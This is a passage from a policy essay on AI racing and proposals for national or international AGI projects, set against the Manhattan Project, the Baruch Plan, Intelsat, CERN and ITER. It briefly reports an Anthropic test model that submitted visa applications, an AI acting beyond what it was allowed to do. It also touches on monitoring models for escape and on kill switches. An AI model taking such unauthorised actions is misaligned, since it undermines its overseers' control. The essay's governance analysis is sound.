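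Adam Thierer's objection concerns competition more directly. His R Street Institute paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In a market, firms find out which ideas work by trying them, whereas officials who owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer would rely instead on broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

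This is a good argument against putting all of a country's AI development in one place. It applies to safety research as well as to products, since separate teams try more ideas. But it doesn't address the argument about racing. Markets discover failures by letting them happen and moving on, which is a poor method if one failure could be catastrophic for everyone. Thierer's general regulations could deal with that danger only if they were strict enough to slow every developer.

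A third proposal is to nationalise companies only after they fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the leading labs might never earn a sustainable profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors only slightly behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic collapsed, the government would turn their research arms into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Their data centres would become regulated public utilities, perhaps with local owners.

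Racing is a minor concern in this plan. Schneier and his co-author complain about "perpetually dueling training runs", but mainly because they waste money and energy. They want public labs to make AI useful, and dismiss AGI as a fanciful and antisocial goal. The plan also allows the remaining private labs to continue. If Google and the Chinese companies were still racing towards AGI, two public labs that had given it up would reduce the number of competitors without giving the leader more time.

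There is some public support for delaying superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Support for a delay does not imply support for a government project to build the technology, since a voter could want the delay and still share Sacks's fear of a government AI.

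### The White House Accord

What the government obtained from the companies in 2026 was a set of promises. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. A company that trains frontier models should:

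1. monitor their capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent outsider assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive all of these reports and make sure that the problems are fixed.

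The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of the four layers limits how large a model a company trains or how fast. Under the accord, if all the signatories pay for audits, none loses ground to another by doing so. A board committee that hears about a serious problem might also order a delay that executives would have avoided. But audits cost little compared with a pause of several months. In Gan's model, even a large rise in every lab's safety spending leaves most of the risk in place.

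The clause in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards has more potential. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let them form a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers already have one, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI version with similar powers could limit racing without a merger by imposing a common rule on when to stop training. It would need a legal basis for its penalties, protection from antitrust suits and some way to bind developers who never signed, none of which the accord provides.

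### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump set up a task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's approach. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the task force's purpose was to ensure that "America continues to lead the World". A task force with that aim has little reason to slow American companies unless an accident forces it to.

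The task force's early work was mostly finding out what the companies were doing. On October 15 it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

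Incident reports could help a government decide when to impose a pause, which it can't do if it learns about dangerous behaviour months later. But a company that expects trouble for reporting incidents may look less hard for them. By mid-October, the task force had also announced nothing that would make the developers wait for each other.

### Control without a merger

Events so far fit Aschenbrenner's forecast less well than the one in *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 paper by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. They argued that the US government was unlikely to gather frontier development into one project because the industry was too large, too valuable to private investors and too entangled with the rest of the economy. They expected officials to gain control one policy measure at a time as they grew more worried about national security, with full nationalisation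 as a last resort.

As predicted, there was no merger, at least up to the end of 2026, and the US government has used a variety of levers: export controls, procurement threats, talks about shares and requests to see models early. In June, for example, an executive order asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

The forecasts of soft nationalisation have been less accurate about control, which has so far been weaker than they predicted. The June order and the accord are both voluntary, and Trump had backed away from a reportedly stronger order weeks before the June one. Biden's earlier reporting rule was compulsory, so in that respect the government has less control than before. The harshest measure, the exclusion of Anthropic, punished a company for keeping restrictions on its model, so the government has so far used its strongest pressure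 for purposes other than safety.

Even if the forecast comes true in full, developers would keep racing unless the levers applied to all the leading ones and controlled their pace. A government with a seat on every board and an inspector in every data centre could order all the companies to pause, but it could also use that access to push them to go faster.

### Europe's public computers

European governments have put money into shared AI facilities, but for a purpose nearly opposite to easing racing pressure. InvestAI, the plan that von der Leyen compared to CERN in February 2025, aimed to mobilise €200 billion. Private investors were to provide €150 billion of this, and €20 billion of the total would support "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in hosting or building them.

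The Commission has also funded a smaller scheme, called RAISE, to give scientists computing power, data and training. It began in November 2025 with a pilot worth €107 million. In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had proposed a much larger "CERN for AI", a single institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

The main reason given for these plans is that Europe has fallen behind in AI. None of the plans would stop a European company, let alone an American one, from training its own models.

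### Talks between the United States and China

The most important foreign rivalry is between the United States and China, so only the two together could remove it. Their leaders discussed AI at two summits in three months in 2026. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the dialogue as an exchange of views. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

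Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. As of late November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi also called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

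The military understanding concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what either country can train. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Bessent says the agreement has "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs must keep their technological lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

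Chip restrictions could lengthen the American lead over foreign rivals, which a national project is supposed to use. But no American company can use that lead while the companies remain separate. In the invented example, if the foreign rival were 15 months behind the leader instead of nine, the leader would still be only two months ahead of its domestic rival. Washington has so far tried to widen the lead over foreign rivals and has left the gap between American companies to the companies themselves.

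The incident channel is a more modest step, but it might do more to reduce racing between the two countries. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states hold back when they think losing control would be bad enough, so an honest account of a rival's serious accident could make both governments more cautious. Neither government would learn from the channel how fast the other was moving. For that, they would have to share information about large training runs and be able to check each other's reports.

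## The Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan as precedents

The United States built the first atomic bombs through a single national project, the Manhattan Project. In 1946, while it was still the only country that had them, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the technology under a single international authority. These are the closest historical precedents for a national and an international AGI project. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly that lasted four years, and the Baruch Plan never got beyond negotiations.

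### The merger with Britain

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) estimates that spending peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP and that the project took roughly three and a half years.

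The Manhattan Project was also a merger of the British and American bomb programmes. Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. But the war left it short of resources, so it paused its own work, joined the American project as a junior partner and sent its experts there. The merger brought in skilled physicists, but one member of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, passed information to the Soviet Union.

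Britain got little lasting access in return. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to cooperate on atomic development, but Truman didn't know about the agreement when he became president, and ignored it when he found out. In August 1946, Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, even with allies. Britain restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952. Smaller members of a coalition AGI project could also contribute early and then lose access. Unlike Britain, they would have a way to enforce the bargain under MacAskill's plan, through divided weights and kill switches.

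### Racing a rival that had given up

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. But *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that by late 1942 the Germans thought their own attempt would probably fail, and that they never built an industrial programme. The Allies were slow to find this out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a mission called Alsos to investigate. By November 1944 its head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

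For about two years, the Americans were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms take more risk when they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The Manhattan Project looks like a real case of this, although the Allies' fear was reasonable given what they knew.

The Manhattan Project didn't slow down once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual change in the project's goal, from deterring Germany to building a first-strike weapon, as attention moved to Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, but few others left for that reason. The project also had a new deadline, because Groves wanted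 a test before Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference. He got one the day before it opened.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution. The Manhattan Project had no close rival, and its leaders had good evidence of this by late 1944, but they found other reasons to hurry. This is a harsh test of the model because the project took place during a war, when every month of fighting cost lives. Still, an AGI project that a government set up to beat China might not slow down if China fell behind, because by then the project could have promised weapons or economic growth to somebody.

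### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

The calculation compares the energy fusion would release in the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the bombings. They found that the losses were always larger. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, and that more work was highly desirable.

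The Manhattan Project therefore took a catastrophic risk seriously despite its hurry. Arthur Compton, one of its scientific leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, though Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such odds.

But the study took only a few physicists' time and, as far as anyone knows, delayed nothing. The delay *c* from the invented example was close to zero here, so we can't tell from this case whether the project would have given up four months for safety. A small group also settled the question in secret, on behalf of everyone else on Earth. And the physicists could put a limit on the danger using a theory they largely understood, whereas AI researchers have no similar way to calculate whether a new model will escape control.

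### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected the American monopoly to last longer. They thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and modern industry, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

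The government, including the Manhattan Project's leaders, had therefore overestimated one rival and underestimated the next. A project that plans to use its lead for safety work has to know how long that lead is.

Spies helped the Soviet programme, and so did the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of how scientists had made the bomb. Groves supported its publication in August 1945, partly to justify the project's cost, and thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors removed from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions, and the deletion drew their attention to the problem.

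The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than its leaders expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes concluded in late 1945 that the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations with the Soviet Union. Secrecy also kept American officials from knowing how weak their position was. A January 1946 war plan assumed that 196 bombs were available, when the country had about seven.

Several generals and writers urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decision not to attack to war weariness, a shortage of bombs, poor intelligence on the location of Soviet facilities, and the likelihood of a general war in Europe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

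### One owner for all dangerous work

The United States tried to turn its temporary lead into a lasting arrangement for international control. In January 1946, Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy, and the committee asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, for a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's leading physicist. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

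The consultants first considered a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban, but they unanimously rejected it (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). Peaceful and military programmes follow nearly the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want the job, yet inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

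The main difficulty was rivalry. As long as each country could do dangerous work itself, it would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from individual countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and run safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection simpler, because anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. The authority would also attract good scientists, since it would do the most advanced work.

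MAGIC rests on much the same reasoning. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that rivals who can monitor each other closely may not need to merge, but the consultants thought monitoring would work only after the dangerous activities had a single owner.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also included safeguards in case the international authority collapsed. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could seize most of them. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, and the report set no date for it to stop making bombs. Even discussing the plan would reduce the American lead. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

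### What Baruch changed and how the Soviet Union replied

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add swift punishment for violations, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

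Baruch justified this in a speech on June 14, 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued that once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left little time for debate.

Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch changed more than enforcement. He left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have let the United States collect secret information and then withdraw without giving up much of its own.

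Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing nearly the opposite order. The United States would destroy its bombs first, and countries would discuss controls afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns or leases them | The authority oversees them; companies may run them | No international ownership |
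| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority manages them and owns their output | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Immediate, with no veto | Left to each country's laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Removed for violations | Kept |

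On December 31, 1946, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan, because it still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators kept talking until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), by which time the Soviet Union had a bomb.

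### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage would favour one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept these risks. American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead in any arms race.

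Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the evidence that he would have stopped it is thin. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Stalin's files. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to offer a coherent alternative in public whether or not he wanted an agreement, so the proposal is weak evidence that he was willing to bargain. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

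Critics of the American position think better diplomacy might have helped. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann argued at the time that Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation would collapse anyway and the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining assets were its uranium supplies and its secret research, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Wu faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

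These criticisms show that the United States offered a poor deal, but not that Stalin would have accepted a better one. It is harder to rule out that an earlier approach would have worked. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks before anyone had a bomb. Soviet spies were already reporting on it, so telling Stalin might have given away little. Roosevelt was unconvinced and came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk.

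Zaidi and Dafoe argue that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. One of their examples is equal nuclear and conventional military strength, which would have made it easier to find a bargain that treated both sides alike. On that point, conditions look better today than in 1946, when the Soviet Union was three years away from its first bomb. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. A large American lead, which a national project would try to create, could therefore make a later agreement with China harder to reach.

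### Lessons for later proposals

Some of Zaidi and Dafoe's other lessons are more encouraging. International ownership of an entire technology, which would normally sound naive, became official American policy within ten months of Hiroshima and won support even from people who cared mainly about American power. But that support was shallow. Baruch and his team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and lost interest when they couldn't get one.

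The consultants also relied on denaturing, a technical fix that didn't work. They hoped that adding other isotopes to reactor fuel would make it very hard to use in bombs, so that countries could safely run their own power plants. Other scientists, and Groves, criticised the idea almost at once. MacAskill's plan depends on a similarly unproven separation between models that can automate AI research and models that can't.

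After the Baruch Plan failed, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

That is a fair lesson about the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have today, but it is less reassuring about racing. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading rivals, built thousands of weapons before they agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. If the main danger from AI comes from the leading developers, measures that only hold back everyone else won't deal with it.

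### Testing the analogy

Uranium was indispensable for atomic energy, and Barnard and colleagues expected no discovery to change that. Designers of an AI project lack this advantage. Advanced chips are also scarce and come from a few suppliers, but developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given capability. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power required to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the level at which Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would begin monitoring.

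Theft also matters more in AI. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and one historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Baruch expected up to 12 months' warning after a government seized a plant, but there might be none if a government seized a data centre that held an AGI's weights.

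The Manhattan Project's planners built new plants with public money and didn't have to absorb an existing industry. An AGI project would have to take over or hire companies with shareholders, customers and rival products. A government today would mainly add secrecy and exclusivity, since those companies already have most of what else it could supply. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at about $80 billion a year, would be effectively beyond the private sector, but by October 2026 Anthropic alone had made deals for $500 billion of computing power.

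Countries would also give up much more by joining an AI monopoly than they would have under the Baruch Plan. In 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth, and the plan's proposed authority could have left most research to individual countries. AI is already used across the economy, and the same model may help with both medical research and hacking, so an authority that owned all the dangerous systems would also own many of the useful ones.

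Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons become less valuable once a country has enough to survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point after which further advances matter less. A state that is behind in AI may therefore never feel safe enough to stop racing.

Most of these differences make AI harder to control than atomic energy, which already proved too hard to control in 1946. The political conditions are more mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than they had been after the war, and that the powers knew more about each other. On the other hand, the danger of atomic bombs was obvious in 1946, whereas people still have to be persuaded that AI is dangerous.

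### The Manhattan Project framing

American officials often describe AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this framing is one of several ways nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons concludes from a closer look at these comparisons that the US government needs time and space to address the threats from advanced AI.

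Gibbons does find the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But governments don't release nuclear weapons to the public, while the harm from AI would often come from other people misusing a model that a company had released. A project modelled on secret weapons development could therefore leave the dangers of ordinary use unsolved, and it would also leave fewer people making the decisions.

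Levin and Maas offer the best reply to critics of the comparison, although they wrote six years earlier. They accept that AI research in 2020 was more open than wartime nuclear physics, and its basic science less mature, but argue that this "need not remain true forever". No amount of money could have produced a bomb by 1935, because physicists didn't yet know which problems to solve. By 1942 they did, and a large engineering effort could build one. If AI research reaches a similar point, which Levin and Maas call a "runway", governments may suddenly have a strong reason to stop cooperating and race to build AGI.

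They took the lack of multibillion-dollar annual funding for AI labs as evidence that AGI was not yet within reach of such an effort. That funding now exists, so their argument is stronger than it was in 2020, but it is still a prediction about what governments may do, and they present it as a danger to plan for. Gibbons objects to treating the Manhattan Project as a model to follow. The case for following it also depends on whether the rival is really racing, and Groves didn't learn whether Germany was until late in the war.

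## CERN, Intelsat, ITER and the Human Genome Project as precedents

Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon, AGI would probably have mostly civilian uses. Proposals for a shared AI project often cite four cases in which governments pooled civilian work: the Intelsat satellite network, the CERN physics laboratory, the ITER fusion reactor in southern France, and the Human Genome Project, which read the human genetic code. None was intended to slow a race, so they are better evidence on whether countries can share a technology and keep others from building it than on whether sharing makes anyone careful.

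### Intelsat's first agreement

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators that it planned a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government objected because officials expected AT&T to serve the busy routes to Europe and neglect developing countries, where they wanted to gain influence and weaken the Soviet Union's. In 1962 Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company that was to build a global system together with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest.

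The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat in August 1964. COMSAT (1978) counted 11 original members. The members pooled the satellites and the equipment for controlling them, while each country kept its own ground stations and the United States kept its rockets.

The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), estimates the cost at $200 million. It gives each member a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the listed quotas add up to 100 only if it is 61.)

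With 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the United States could win any ordinary vote. Decisions on fourteen major matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these matters, the extra share fell to 8.5 points if members hadn't agreed after 60 days.

Those thresholds look carefully chosen. Britain had 8.4 points, just short of 8.5, so the United States always needed at least two allies for a major decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States could eventually pass one with their support even if all of Europe objected. The other members had only 39 points in total, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States.

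Later members of Intelsat could hold quotas totaling no more than 17%, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61% to 50.6% (61 × 0.83), but no lower. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first, Early Bird, launched in April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. That was about two years later than the treaty's target, but only five years after the signing.

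### How the American share fell

Intelsat's other members accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on a permanent arrangement, and everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk by then. American negotiators knew they were trading later influence for control of the early decisions, which they thought mattered most.

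Talks on Intelsat's definitive agreements opened in February 1969. Members had hoped to have the agreements in force by January 1970, but they didn't settle on a text until May 1971. The agreements opened for signature on August 20, 1971 (Malta's foreign ministry, 1971) and took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also ended COMSAT's role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

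The definitive agreements weakened Intelsat's exclusivity too. The 1964 interim agreements committed members to a single global commercial system, and Forethought reports that they disallowed regional ones. But they set no penalty for building a separate system, and a member could leave at three months' notice. The United States wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, but other members won a procedure for setting them up, although the definitive agreements still referred to a single system.

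### Intelsat's rivals

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Intersputnik's small size is weak evidence that Intelsat could hold back a competitor, because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had no strong reason to want an international network when most of its long-distance calls were domestic.

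Before the 1964 Intelsat talks, European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but they realised that they lacked the technology and negotiated the best deal they could get. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners didn't use them commercially. American control of launches held Europe back for a time, but that condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

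AT&T was the most capable rival in 1960, but it never built its satellite network. Congress, not Intelsat, prevented it by giving the job to COMSAT two years before Intelsat existed.

Intelsat still faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. This forced it to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also cared less about using satellites to win friends. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

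### Does Intelsat fit AGI?

Forethought's report, which preceded MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" design, presents Intelsat as a useful addition to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN because satellites, like AGI, were both commercially and strategically valuable. The report doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model. The United States could have built the network alone, and no ally put much pressure on it to share. It shared because a joint system would win more goodwill and because it needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The United States needs allies more today because of their place in the chip supply chain.

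Intelsat was also set up quickly. The interim agreements came only two years after the act of Congress, because the United States negotiated with a few allies and put off the hardest questions. That speed would appeal to a government that expected AGI within five years.

The choice of satellite design is the part of Intelsat's history most relevant to racing. AT&T's medium-altitude satellites used more developed technology and would probably have provided an international network soonest. The American government pushed instead for satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because these could serve poorer countries with simpler ground stations. So a government used its control of a project to choose a better design over one that could be ready sooner. But its reasons were political and military, and it was still hurrying to score a victory in the space race and to get satellites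 working before companies laid new transatlantic cables. Intelsat's founders were trying to finish sooner, so the case doesn't show that a multinational project would accept a long delay for safety.

Forethought concedes that an AGI project would differ from Intelsat in several ways. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Larger gains might make a deal easier to reach, because even a small share would be worth having, but they would also make it more tempting to break the deal and build AGI alone.

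Military use is a bigger problem. Armed forces built their own classified satellites outside Intelsat, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn from them. This did Intelsat little harm. An AGI project that also exempted military systems might fail at its main purpose, since each member's armed forces could keep racing to build their own frontier models.

Forethought also notes that governments had developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies develop AI and own almost all the chips. The original bargain also depended on an American lead that everyone expected to shrink. If AGI instead made the leader stronger every year, the United States would have less reason to offer a later renegotiation, and its allies would have less reason to believe the offer. Forethought accepts the first of these points but thinks none of the differences invalidates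 the model. It takes no position on whether an international AGI project is a good idea.

One objection is that a project with many members would spread the technology it was supposed to control. Intelsat's members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own network. The treaty also excluded anything to do with rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads. An ally could therefore learn to build a satellite but still depend on the United States to launch it.

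Access to chips might limit who can develop AI, as access to rockets limited who could launch satellites, but it would be a weaker barrier to anyone who stole an AGI's weights. Forethought does not settle how a project could share useful capabilities while holding back dangerous ones. It suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders, possibly just the Five Eyes countries, and restricted access to everyone else. That should reduce leaks, but it would also give the countries with restricted access a reason to start their own programmes, as Europe did with Ariane.

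### CERN

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, partly so that their physicists could compete with richer American laboratories. They shared the cost of particle accelerators that no member wanted to pay for alone. The first accelerator was running by 1957. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

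CERN has never had exclusive rights in its field, and its main rival for decades was the United States. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider from the 1980s until CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook it in 2009. The United States also began building the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been much more powerful than CERN's machine. Congress cancelled it in 1993 because of its rising cost, and in 1997 the United States agreed to help build the Large Hadron Collider, though nothing prohibited it from building a rival.

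This kind of arrangement has lasted because little depends on who makes a discovery first. If Fermilab finds a particle before CERN does, CERN's physicists lose some prestige but can still use the published results. No member gains a weapon or a market by leaving, and no outsider is in danger if it falls behind. CERN's funding is still not guaranteed. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reported in May that scientists had settled the case for its next collider but governments hadn't agreed on how to fund it.

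CERN is good evidence that countries can fund open research together for 70 years. An AI laboratory that published safety methods would be in a similar position, but one that built AGI would not, because whoever came second might lose a great deal.

### ITER

ITER is meant to show that fusion can work on an industrial scale. The idea came out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the United States left in 1998 because of the €10 billion price and came back in 2003 after designers had halved it. The partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build the reactor, and signed the treaty in 2006.

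Europe, as the host, pays almost half of ITER's construction costs. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay equal shares of the rest (ITER, 2026). The members must decide the most important matters unanimously. They mostly contribute finished components instead of money, so that each country's industry learns how to build a fusion reactor.

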